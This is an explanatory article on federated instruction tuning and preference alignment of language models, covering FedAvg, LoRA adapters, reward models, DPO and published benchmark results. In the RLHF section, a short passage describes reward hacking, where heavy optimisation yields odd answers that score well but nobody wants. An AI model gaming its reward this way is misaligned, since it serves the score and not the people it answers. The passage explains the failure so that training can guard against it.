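# Federated instruction tuning and preference alignment of language models

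## How models are trained on instructions and preferences that stay with clients

Federated learning trains one model on data held by many separate parties, without any of them handing the data over. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a coordinator, which merges the results. Researchers at Google named the method in 2016, when they had in mind the photos people take and the messages they type on their phones. More recently, the method has been applied to the last stages of building a chatbot, in which developers teach a language model to follow instructions (instruction tuning) and then to give the kind of answer people prefer (preference alignment).

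Suppose a company has put a small language model on people's phones. The app sometimes shows two answers to a question, and the user taps the better one. After some months each user has made a few hundred of these choices, some of them about a rash or a divorce, and most users would not agree to upload them. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from roughly this situation. Five hospitals, each with a few hundred answers that its own doctors have rated, would be in the same position. No single phone or hospital has enough data to train a useful model, but the combined data from many phones or several hospitals might be enough.

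The company could instead pay people to rate answers, which is the usual practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to produce the training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. Wu and colleagues give the difference between paid raters and actual users as a reason for collecting preferences from users.

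Clients hold the data, and a server coordinates the training. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers split a public dataset among pretend clients and train a model with about 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), which is small by commercial standards.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard recipe is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. It runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model. Each of those clients takes a number of training steps on its own data, and each step nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on the examples. The clients upload their new parameters. The server then replaces the old model with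 a weighted average:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k\,\theta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients taking part in round $t$, $\theta_k^{t}$ stands for client $k$'s parameters after local training, and $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds.

For example, two clinics with 300 and 100 examples might start from a model in which one parameter equals 0.50. Training at the larger clinic moves it to 0.70, and training at the smaller clinic moves it to 0.10. The server weights each value by that clinic's share of the examples, which gives 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55. It does the same for every other parameter, and the next round starts from the results.

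If each client took exactly one step, using all its data, this average would equal an ordinary training step on the pooled data. Clients take many steps between uploads because uploading is slow. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone could upload at most 1 MB per second and that computation on the phone was negligible by comparison. Taking more steps on each client reduced the number of rounds they needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

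McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a useful model. They used two small networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same parameters, but it was bad when they had started from different random ones. In FedAvg, clients always share a starting point because each begins the round from the server's model.

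When clients' data differ, taking many local steps can move the server's model away from the one that minimises the total loss. Suppose two clients hold equal amounts of data, and for some parameter $w$ the first client's loss is $9w^2$ and the second's is $(w-1)^2$. The total is lowest at 0.1, close to the first client's minimum because that client's loss rises much faster away from its minimum. But if both clients train to the end before they report, the first returns 0, the second returns 1, and the server averages them to get 0.5. The next round gives 0.5 again. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call this client drift in *SCAFFOLD*, and they prove that it persists even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. Smaller local steps reduce the drift but slow training. In their method, the server and each client keep running estimates of their update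 directions, and each client corrects its local steps by the difference between its estimate and the server's.

### Why clients usually send only an adapter

A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. Few clients could train a model that large or upload it every round. In *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) call full-model training impractical in federated settings for these reasons, and they add that the model's owner may not want to distribute it.

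The usual way round this is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A model's parameters sit mostly in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 8. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together make up the adapter. $B$ starts at zero, so adding the adapter does not change the model's behavior until training begins. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its rank-8 adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

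Developers often put adapters on only some of the matrices, which reduces uploads further. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up for its software framework in which the fixed model has 6,738 million parameters and a client sends 4.194 million per round, or 0.06% as many. At two bytes per parameter and McMahan and colleagues' upload speed of 1 MB per second, this takes about eight seconds, compared with almost four hours for the full model.

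Averaging adapters introduces an error because the change to the model is the product $BA$, but the server normally averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. The product of the two averages differs from the average of the products. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose one client has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another has $B = 3$ and $A = 3$. Their changes are 1 and 9, which average to 5, but the server averages each factor to 2 and gets 4. The difference comes from cross terms that multiply one client's $B$ by another's $A$, as the formula in *PreLort* (2026) shows. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error can grow with the number of local steps, and it compounds from round to round. Several groups have proposed exact alternatives, but *AFLoRA* (2025) still treats plain averaging of the two factors as the field's most representative baseline.

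### Training on instructions

FedAvg works with any loss, so clients can switch from one kind of training to another by changing the loss they minimise locally. The rest of the round stays the same.

For instruction tuning, each example is an instruction $x$ and a good response $y$. Ye and colleagues give the instruction "What is the full name of ICML, an AI conference?" with the response "International Conference on Machine Learning." A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss adds up how improbable the model found each token of the response:

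$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}\big)$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the response, $y_{<j}$ stands for the response tokens before it, and $n$ is the response's length. If a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. A model certain of all three would have a loss of zero.

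The sum includes only the response tokens. The model reads the instruction as context, but the loss excludes its predictions of the instruction's tokens, because the aim is to teach it to answer questions rather than write them.

### Preference pairs and reward models

People can pick the better of two responses much more quickly than they can write a good one, and they can often do so even when they lack the skill to write either response themselves. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the other response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose").

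To learn from these pairs, developers usually assume that a numerical reward $r(x,y)$ lies behind the choices, and that a larger gap in reward makes a choice more predictable. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives this an exact form. The probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

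The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by removing its last layer and having it output a single number. Its loss on a preference pair is

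$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is 0.13 when the margin is 2, 0.69 when it is 0, and 2.13 when it is −2. Training therefore pushes preferred answers up and the others down, and the pairs that the model has the wrong way round push hardest. In the federated version each client minimises this loss on its own pairs and the server averages the results. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, set it up this way.

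The reward model only judges. To change what the language model writes, Ouyang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, specifically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts the language model a little towards the answers that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

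Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which training began. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers generated by the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

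Without that penalty, extensive optimisation tends to produce strange answers that score well but that nobody would want, because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those in its training data. Researchers call this reward hacking. The penalty also keeps the language model from giving only a handful of high-scoring replies.

### DPO: the same goal without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets rid of both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known fact about the penalised objective above, which is that its best solution has a closed form:

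$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that rises with the reward, and rescales so that they sum to one. $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also runs backwards:

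$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What is left expresses the reward margin through the language model's own probabilities, and it can go straight into the reward model's loss. Let $\rho(y)$ be the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how many times as likely the answer $y$ is under the model in training as under the reference model. The loss is then

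$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred answer and the other answer to prompt $x$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as it was and the other answer half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

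Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other one less likely, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate. In their experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty still enters the loss through the reference model's probabilities.

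Ye and colleagues chose DPO for federated training because a reward model would add another stage of rounds, and because reinforcement learning is unstable, which is a bigger problem when restarting a run means going back to every client. In their version, FedDPO, each client runs DPO on its own preference pairs, FedAvg combines the adapters, and all clients use the same reference model, which stays fixed throughout training.

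### What leaves the client

In federated instruction tuning and in FedDPO, clients upload adapter parameters each round, and the server needs their example counts to weight the average. Clients who train a shared reward model also upload parameters, but only for the model that judges answers, not the one that writes them. Wu and colleagues use a judge that needs less computation, a "binary selector" that looks at two answers and picks one. The more elaborate of their two methods uses several selectors, and clients also report losses, which measure how badly each selector predicts their choices, so that the server can group clients with similar preferences. In other designs, the server combines scores for candidate answers, and each score is a single number, far smaller than any adapter.

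Keeping raw data on the client does not by itself guarantee privacy, because the text can sometimes be reconstructed from the updates the client sends. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) recovered text in some cases even from updates with protective noise added. Sending only an adapter does not prevent such leaks either. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) showed that a malicious server can tamper with the model it sends to clients and then reconstruct private examples from the adapter's gradients.

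### Different questions or opposite answers

Clients' data can differ in two ways that look alike from the server's side and call for different remedies.

Two clients have a domain difference when they ask a model about different things but would prefer the same answers. For example, a cancer clinic and a children's hospital ask different questions, but if both saw the same two answers about a drug dose, they would pick the same one. A preference conflict occurs when clients prefer different answers to the same question, as when two phone users ask how vaccines work and one chooses a plain answer for beginners while the other chooses a technical one.

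*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field, describes clients by the distribution of their inputs $x$ and the distribution of labels $y$ they give to an input. If only the inputs vary between clients, the problem is well specified, at least in principle, and a single shared model may be the right goal. If clients label the same input differently, some form of personalisation (a separate model, or part of one, for each client) "may be essential".

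The reward margin explains why. Under a domain difference, one reward function can give every client's preferred answer a positive margin, and the difficulty is finding that function. Under a preference conflict, no single reward function can satisfy both phone users, because the first needs the margin between the plain and the technical answer to be above zero and the second needs it to be below. If such users are evenly split, averaging pulls the margin towards zero, where both answers get the same reward.

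Methods that correct client drift, such as SCAFFOLD, therefore help with only one of the two problems. They steer the shared model towards the lowest total loss. That works well for the two hospitals, but for the two phone users it produces a compromise or favours whichever user has more data, and better optimisation only reaches that result faster. The phone users need separate models, a model for each group, or an explicit decision about how much weight each person's preferences get.

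Papers do not always distinguish the two kinds of heterogeneity. Wu and colleagues use "preference heterogeneity" for clients whose instructions and preferences both vary, while Kim and colleagues use it only for clients who may label the same pair in opposite ways. A method that handles "heterogeneity" in one experiment may therefore not have been tested on the kind in another. Real clients probably show a mixture, and which kind a disagreement belongs to can depend on how much detail the prompt includes. Two doctors may disagree about a dose only because one of them is picturing a six-year-old, and adding the patient's age to the prompt would resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about whether an answer should contain jokes, more detail about the question won't help, because the model needs information about who is asking.

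## FedIT and OpenFedLLM: the first instruction-tuning experiments

Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, were the first to apply FedAvg to instruction tuning. They named the method FedIT and released their code as the package Shepherd. They started with LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The data came from Databricks-dolly-15k, a public set of about 15,000 instructions and responses written by employees of the software company Databricks. It covers eight kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification and question answering.

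They split the data among 100 simulated clients in unequal amounts, and each client held only some of the eight kinds. In each of 20 training rounds, the server picked five clients at random, and each made one pass over its own examples and sent back a LoRA adapter with 17.9 million parameters. With this light schedule, a client had about a 36% chance of never being picked (0.95 to the power of 20), so the final model probably learned from only about two-thirds of the clients.

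For the test, Zhang and colleagues took 20 questions from the Vicuna chatbot project, of kinds that the training data did not include. OpenAI's GPT-4 read the federated model's answer next to another model's answer and gave each a score from 1 to 10. It scored every pair three times, and the researchers averaged the results. These are the totals over the 20 questions, out of a possible 200:

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Federated model's total |
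|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without instruction tuning | 114.0 | 131.7 |
| One client alone (brainstorming) | 120.0 | 131.0 |
| One client alone (closed question answering) | 116.1 | 129.0 |
| One client alone (classification and brainstorming) | 121.3 | 131.8 |
| Model trained on all the data in one place | 142.2 | 130.7 |

The federated model's total varies a little because GPT-4 scored it afresh against each opponent. Its score was about 60% of the way from the untuned model's score to that of the model trained on all the data. That gap is only about 1.4 points per question, though, and the test had only 20 questions.

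One of the questions was what would have happened if Isaac Newton had focused on biology. The federated model's output was two sentences about evolution, genetics and vaccines, identical to the first two sentences of the centralised model's answer. A model trained on one client's classification and brainstorming examples generated the answer that Newton might have found that living things contain carbon, then generated three more questions, one about renewable energy.

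Zhang and colleagues credit the federated model's lead over models trained on single clients to the variety of its training data. They also argue that differences between clients, which usually hurt federated learning, can help here. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the local models had about a hundredth of the data and hardly any training, as well as less variety. An average client had about 150 examples, so at 32 examples per step, a single pass takes five training steps. A test of variety would need to compare models trained on equal amounts of data, one using a single kind of task and the other using all eight.

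### OpenFedLLM's set-up

Two larger software packages followed. FederatedScope-LLM (2023) added more training sets and evaluation tasks, but according to Ye and colleagues, FedAvg was the only combining rule in both it and Shepherd. In February 2024, Ye and colleagues released OpenFedLLM, with seven combining rules and separate experiments on general, financial, medical and programming data.

OpenFedLLM used Llama2-7B as its base model, compressed to one byte per parameter so that a client's training would fit on a single consumer graphics card. The general experiment used 20,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with responses that GPT-4 wrote, split at random among 20 clients so that each had about 1,000. Training ran for 200 rounds. In each round, the server picked two clients, and each trained for 10 steps of 16 examples.

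The upload of 4.194 million parameters per round needs correcting for these runs. That figure is for a rank-8 adapter on two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, and Ye and colleagues used rank 8 for their preference experiments. They report rank 32 for instruction tuning, which on the same matrices gives about 16.8 million parameters, still only 0.25% of the model.

### Six variations on FedAvg

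The other six rules come from earlier work on federated learning, mostly with small image classifiers. Both FedProx and SCAFFOLD change how the clients train. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's loss, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^t\rVert^2$, where $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows as the client's parameters $\theta$ move away from the model $\theta^t$ that the server sent out. SCAFFOLD corrects each local step for client drift.

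The remaining four leave the clients alone and change how the server uses their average. FedAvgM adds momentum. The server takes the difference between the clients' average and its current model, $\Delta^t$, and adds to it a fraction $\gamma$ of its previous movement:

$$m^t = \gamma\, m^{t-1} + \Delta^t, \qquad \theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta\, m^t$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's step size, and with $\gamma = 0$ and $\eta = 1$ the rule is plain FedAvg. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the clients' average update changes a parameter by 0.1 in the first round. Another change of 0.1 in the second round raises $m$ to 0.19, while a change of −0.1 brings it to −0.01. Momentum speeds up changes that persist from round to round and damps those that reverse. FedAdagrad, FedYogi and FedAdam, known together as FedOpt, also scale the step separately for each parameter, with smaller steps for parameters that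 have a history of large changes.

### Every rule beat training alone

Ye and colleagues compared all seven with "local" training, in which one client trains on its own data and never communicates. In the table, the MT-Bench score rates answers in two-turn conversations out of 10, and the MBPP score is the share of short Python exercises that the model solves at its first attempt.

| Data | Clients (picked per round) | Measure | One client alone | FedAvg | Best rule |
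|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 20 (2) | MT-Bench average | 2.844 | 3.346 | SCAFFOLD, 3.488 |
| Finance | 50 (5) | Accuracy over four tests | 0.699 | 0.791 | SCAFFOLD, 0.807 |
| Medicine | 20 (2) | Accuracy over nine tests | 0.398 | 0.446 | FedAvg, FedProx and FedAdagrad, 0.446 |
| Code | 10 (2) | MBPP | 0.168 | 0.231 | FedAdagrad, 0.244 |

All seven rules did better than local training on all four of these measures. Results on individual tests were less consistent. On BBH, a set of reasoning problems, FedAvg scored slightly lower than the local model, at 32.20 against 32.53. Most of the MT-Bench gain came in the first turn of the conversation, where the score rose from 3.850 to 4.650, while the second-turn score rose only from 1.838 to 2.025. An average of 3.3 out of 10 is still poor for a chatbot, so these experiments show a modest improvement in a weak model.

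On MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, the FedAvg model got 24.1% right and the local model 20.4%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. The models probably often failed to reply in the format the scoring program expects, so some of FedAvg's improvement may come from giving answers the program can read rather than from medical knowledge.

No rule won everywhere. FedYogi had the highest score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but it came second to last on finance. SCAFFOLD led on both MT-Bench and finance, which is a little surprising, because Ye and colleagues had split each dataset at random and so left little client drift to correct. Some of these leads may just be luck. (A later benchmark, *FedLLM-Bench* (2024), uses datasets in which clients really do differ, for example in language and in the quality and amount of their data.)

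In *FlowerTune*, Gao, Scamarcia and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of comparison with a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, on datasets from the same four fields. Among FedAvg, FedProx, FedAvgM and FlexLoRA (a rule designed for clients with adapters of different sizes), the average score ranged from 65.4% to 68.3% on finance and from 43.5% to 46.8% on code. The differences were larger on general knowledge, mainly because FlexLoRA did badly. Again, different rules won in different fields. Changing the base model had a much larger effect. Under FedAvg, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with its developer's instruction-tuned version raised the general-knowledge score from 42.8% to 64.5%. Clients should probably focus on choosing the base model and worry little about the combining rule.

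### Beating GPT-4 at financial sentiment

In their abstract, Ye and colleagues report that federated training on financial data produced a model that outperformed GPT-4 "by a significant margin", while training on one client's data did not. This matches their results on the three tests they could run on GPT-4, where GPT-4's average accuracy was 0.731, compared with 0.832 for the model trained with FedAvg and 0.722 for the model trained on a single client's data.

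But the task was narrow. The model reads a headline, a post or a sentence from the financial news and labels its sentiment, and the training responses were three tokens long on average. Most of the margin also came from one test:

| Test | GPT-4 | FedAvg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 0.834 | 0.851 | 0.017 |
| FiQA-SA | 0.545 | 0.800 | 0.255 |
| TFNS | 0.813 | 0.846 | 0.033 |

FiQA-SA's original labels are numbers from −1 to 1, so whoever prepares the test has to choose where "neutral" begins and ends. A model can learn these cutoffs from labelled examples, while a general model such as GPT-4 has to guess them. This probably explains some of the 25-point gap, though Ye and colleagues didn't check.

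The result was fair for early 2024, and it showed that clients with a specific labelling task can get more from their own pooled examples than from a much larger general model. It doesn't show that federated training produces a better financial assistant than GPT-4, and it doesn't cover proprietary models released since.

### How much of the gain is just more data?

In OpenFedLLM's general experiment, the local model had 1,000 training examples, while the federated model could draw on 20,000. In the finance experiment, the numbers were 200 and 10,000. Almost any way of using 20 or 50 times as much data should help, so beating local training mainly shows that FedAvg doesn't cancel the benefit of the extra data.

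The amount of training differed too. If the local model trained on the same schedule of 200 rounds and 10 steps, it went through its 1,000 examples 32 times, whereas the federated run went through the 20,000 about three times. That much repetition on a small dataset risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at everything else. Ye and colleagues suspect something like this on MMLU, where the local model scored 38.70 and FedAvg 45.13, and suggest that the federated models better preserved what Llama2 already knew. If so, much of that gap is damage from local training, and the client might have done as well by leaving the model alone. Their table doesn't include the untuned model's score, which would have settled the question.

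The more important missing row is a centralised baseline, a model trained on all the clients' data in one place. The gap between the local and centralised scores measures how much the other clients' data improve the model. The gap between the federated and centralised scores measures how much of that improvement the clients lose by not pooling their data.

Zhang and colleagues did include this baseline, and their federated model scored 11.5 points below it. They attributed part of the gap to clients with very different kinds of instructions pulling the model in different directions. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) report results that point to another cause. They compared FedIT with centralised training for three older base models on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. FedIT scored 2.8 to 6.3 points lower.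 With a 13-billion-parameter Llama2 and the Dolly data, for instance, FedIT scored 52.4 and centralised training 58.7.

FedIT averages the two LoRA matrices separately, which introduces the cross-term error. FLoRA avoids the error by stacking the clients' matrices instead of averaging them. In the same experiment it scored 58.5, almost level with centralised training, but it required 17.3 GB of traffic instead of 2.6 GB. FLoRA's score suggests that most of the loss on IFEval came from how the server merged the adapters, and little from keeping the data apart. The loss was smaller on other tests. With the same base model, FedIT finished within two points of centralised training on MMLU and within 0.1 on MT-Bench.

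Federated methods sometimes beat the centralised model in these experiments, so it may not be a strict upper limit. Centralised training can also suffer from a bad learning rate or too many passes over the data. Abourayya and colleagues were also promoting their own method, in which clients exchange written answers instead of adapters, and had no particular reason to get the best possible results from FedIT.

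### Newer base models

Llama2-7B came out in 2023, and a better base model might gain less from other clients' data. Two papers from May 2026 report local, federated and centralised scores with newer models.

Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeFlowerTune*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on real Android phones and small NVIDIA boards, with the data split roughly equally among 100 clients, 10 of which took part in each round. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, simulated five institutions that all took part in every round, using base models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows results from Geng and colleagues' three main tests and, for the simulated institutions, from Qwen3-8B with LoRA. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

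| Test | Base model | Untuned | One client alone | FedAvg | All data in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63.2 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56.0 | 59.3 | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.1 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Qwen3-8B | – | 55.4 | 68.3 | 69.6 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | Qwen3-8B | – | 54.7 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
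| FPB (financial sentiment) | Qwen3-8B | – | 69.1 | 86.3 | 87.2 |
| FiQA-SA (financial sentiment) | Qwen3-8B | – | 65.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

FedAvg still outperforms local training and closes most of the gap to the centralised score. The first three rows are the most informative because they include the untuned model. In those rows, FedAvg achieved 85% to 90% of the improvement from centralised training, while a client training alone achieved 27% to 52%. Local training therefore helped here, whereas in OpenFedLLM it may not have.

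However, FedAvg needed 95 hours and 94 GB of traffic across all the clients to reach 66% on SocialIQA. When Geng and colleagues tried a larger model, with 1 billion parameters, the devices ran out of memory under every method except one that keeps nearly all of the model on the server. So for now the phone company with a few hundred ratings per user is limited to very small models, unless it is willing to keep most of the model on its server.

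The evidence from Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues looks stronger. They tried nine base models on medicine and seven on finance, each with three methods that train only a small number of parameters, and the federated model beat the average single-institution model in all 96 combinations. I would discount the size of the gain, though, because of how they divided the data.

Each institution received a different mix of labels. For the medical exams, the label is the letter of the correct option, so one hospital might receive mostly questions whose answer is A and another mostly questions whose answer is C. No real hospital's data look like this. A model trained at the first hospital can learn to favour A, which lowers its score on a test with a more even mix. Merging the five models cancels out these biases, and the improvement counts as a benefit of collaboration even if no medical knowledge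 has passed between the hospitals.

Some of the financial results fit this explanation. With LoRA, Qwen3-4B scored 65.5% on FiQA-SA at the average single institution and 88.5% after federated training. With IA3, which trains far fewer parameters and so has less capacity to absorb a lopsided mix, the scores were 85.4% and 85.9%. The gain from federated training fell from 23 points to 0.5, mostly because the single institutions scored much higher. Two other models showed a similar pattern, but Qwen3-8B did the opposite and had its worst local score with IA3. The experiments used only one random seed, and the researchers work for Sherpa.ai, which sells the federated learning platform used in the experiments.

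The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has less than a quarter of Llama2-7B's parameters, reached 83.1% on FPB and 85.9% on FiQA-SA after federated training. High scores on this task no longer require a large model, and beating a general chatbot such as GPT-4 on it is little evidence of ability on other tasks.

All of these newer tests have a small set of correct labels. It is less clear whether the gain over local training is as large for open-ended instructions, which FedIT and OpenFedLLM set out to teach. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) reports federated training of two base models on the general Alpaca instructions. Llama-3.2-3B matched or exceeded the untuned model on three standard tests and fell 0.1 to 0.5 points below it on a fourth, while the smaller TinyLlama got slightly worse. General instruction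 data may have little left to add to these scores, but these tests would also miss improvements in how helpful or readable the answers are.

An average over clients can also hide which clients benefit. The five-institution study reports the mean of its single-institution scores, so a bank with most of the data can't tell from that mean whether joining would be worthwhile. In OpenFedLLM's one experiment with clients from four fields, the client with the financial data did better training alone.

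## Clients whose instructions come from different fields

In most of the experiments so far, the clients' data all came from one field. Ye and colleagues also tried four clients from different fields, with 5,000 examples each. One had general instructions, another mathematics problems, the third programming tasks, and the fourth financial text to label by sentiment. They trained one model on each client's data alone and a fifth with FedAvg on all four, then tested all five in every field.

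| Model | General chat (MT-Bench, first turn) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Finance (FPB, F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General client alone | 4.288 | 0.061 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Mathematics client alone | 4.213 | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.420 |
| Code client alone | 4.100 | 0.052 | 0.165 | 0.511 |
| Finance client alone | 2.213 | 0.055 | 0.122 | 0.834 |
| FedAvg | 4.600 | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.805 |

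FedAvg had the best average rank, at 1.75. (Ye and colleagues print 1.4, apparently because they divided the sum of four ranks by five, but correcting this doesn't change the order of the models.) It even beat the general client at general chat, but in each of the other three fields, the specialist client's own model did better. The mathematics client would lose more than a quarter of its correct answers by switching to the shared model. The gap on code is only five of HumanEval's 164 problems, so it may be due to chance.

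Whether a client should join therefore depends on how the client will use the model. A bank that only labels headlines should keep its own model, but one that also wants to chat with the model should probably take the shared one, because the finance client's model had been trained only on short labels and was very poor at conversation.

One likely cause of the specialists' losses is dilution. If the mathematics client moves a parameter by 0.4 and the other three leave it unchanged, the average moves by only 0.1. Another likely cause is that one small adapter has to serve four fields. The results can't separate these two causes without a centralised baseline. Disagreement between the fields isn't a cause, since a correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't make a sentiment label wrong.

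How much averaging lowers accuracy depends on how specialised the clients are. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) divided six text-classification tasks among 12 clients in five ways, from one task per client to a nearly even mix. The table shows average accuracy (%) on each client's own mix of tasks.

| Clients' data | One client alone | Averaged adapter |
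|---|---|---|
| One task each | 75.8 | 61.0 |
| Very uneven mix | 73.8 | 68.6 |
| Uneven mix | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Moderately uneven mix | 68.6 | 71.5 |
| Nearly even mix | 64.6 | 70.1 |

Averaging lowered scores by 15 points at one extreme and raised them by 5 at the other. But these were small models that only choose labels, and models that write text seem to lose less. In *Unlocking Personalized Knowledge in Federated Large Language Model*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) used Rouge-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces in the same order. With one kind of Dolly task per client, FedAvg scored 41.2 out of 100 and local training 41.9. With a general, a financial and a medical client, FedAvg scored 29.4 and local training 30.3.

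### FedHDS: training on about 1% of the examples

A client with one kind of task can easily train too long on it. FedHDS, from Qin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models*, has each client train on a few representative examples instead. The server helps to choose them without seeing any text:

1. The client runs each of its examples through the model and records the internal vector for the last token at every layer. Qin and colleagues use all the layers because no single one was best at separating kinds of instruction.
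2. A program called t-SNE compresses these vectors to two numbers per example, which places the examples on a flat map with similar ones close together.
3. The client groups neighbouring examples into clusters and sends the server only the centre of each cluster, which is a pair of numbers and not a real example.
4. The server clusters the centres from all of that round's clients. From each group it keeps the one nearest the middle and tells the clients which of their centres it has kept.
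5. For each centre that the server kept, the client picks the nearest real example. It trains on these examples alone, and the server combines the adapters with FedAvg as usual.

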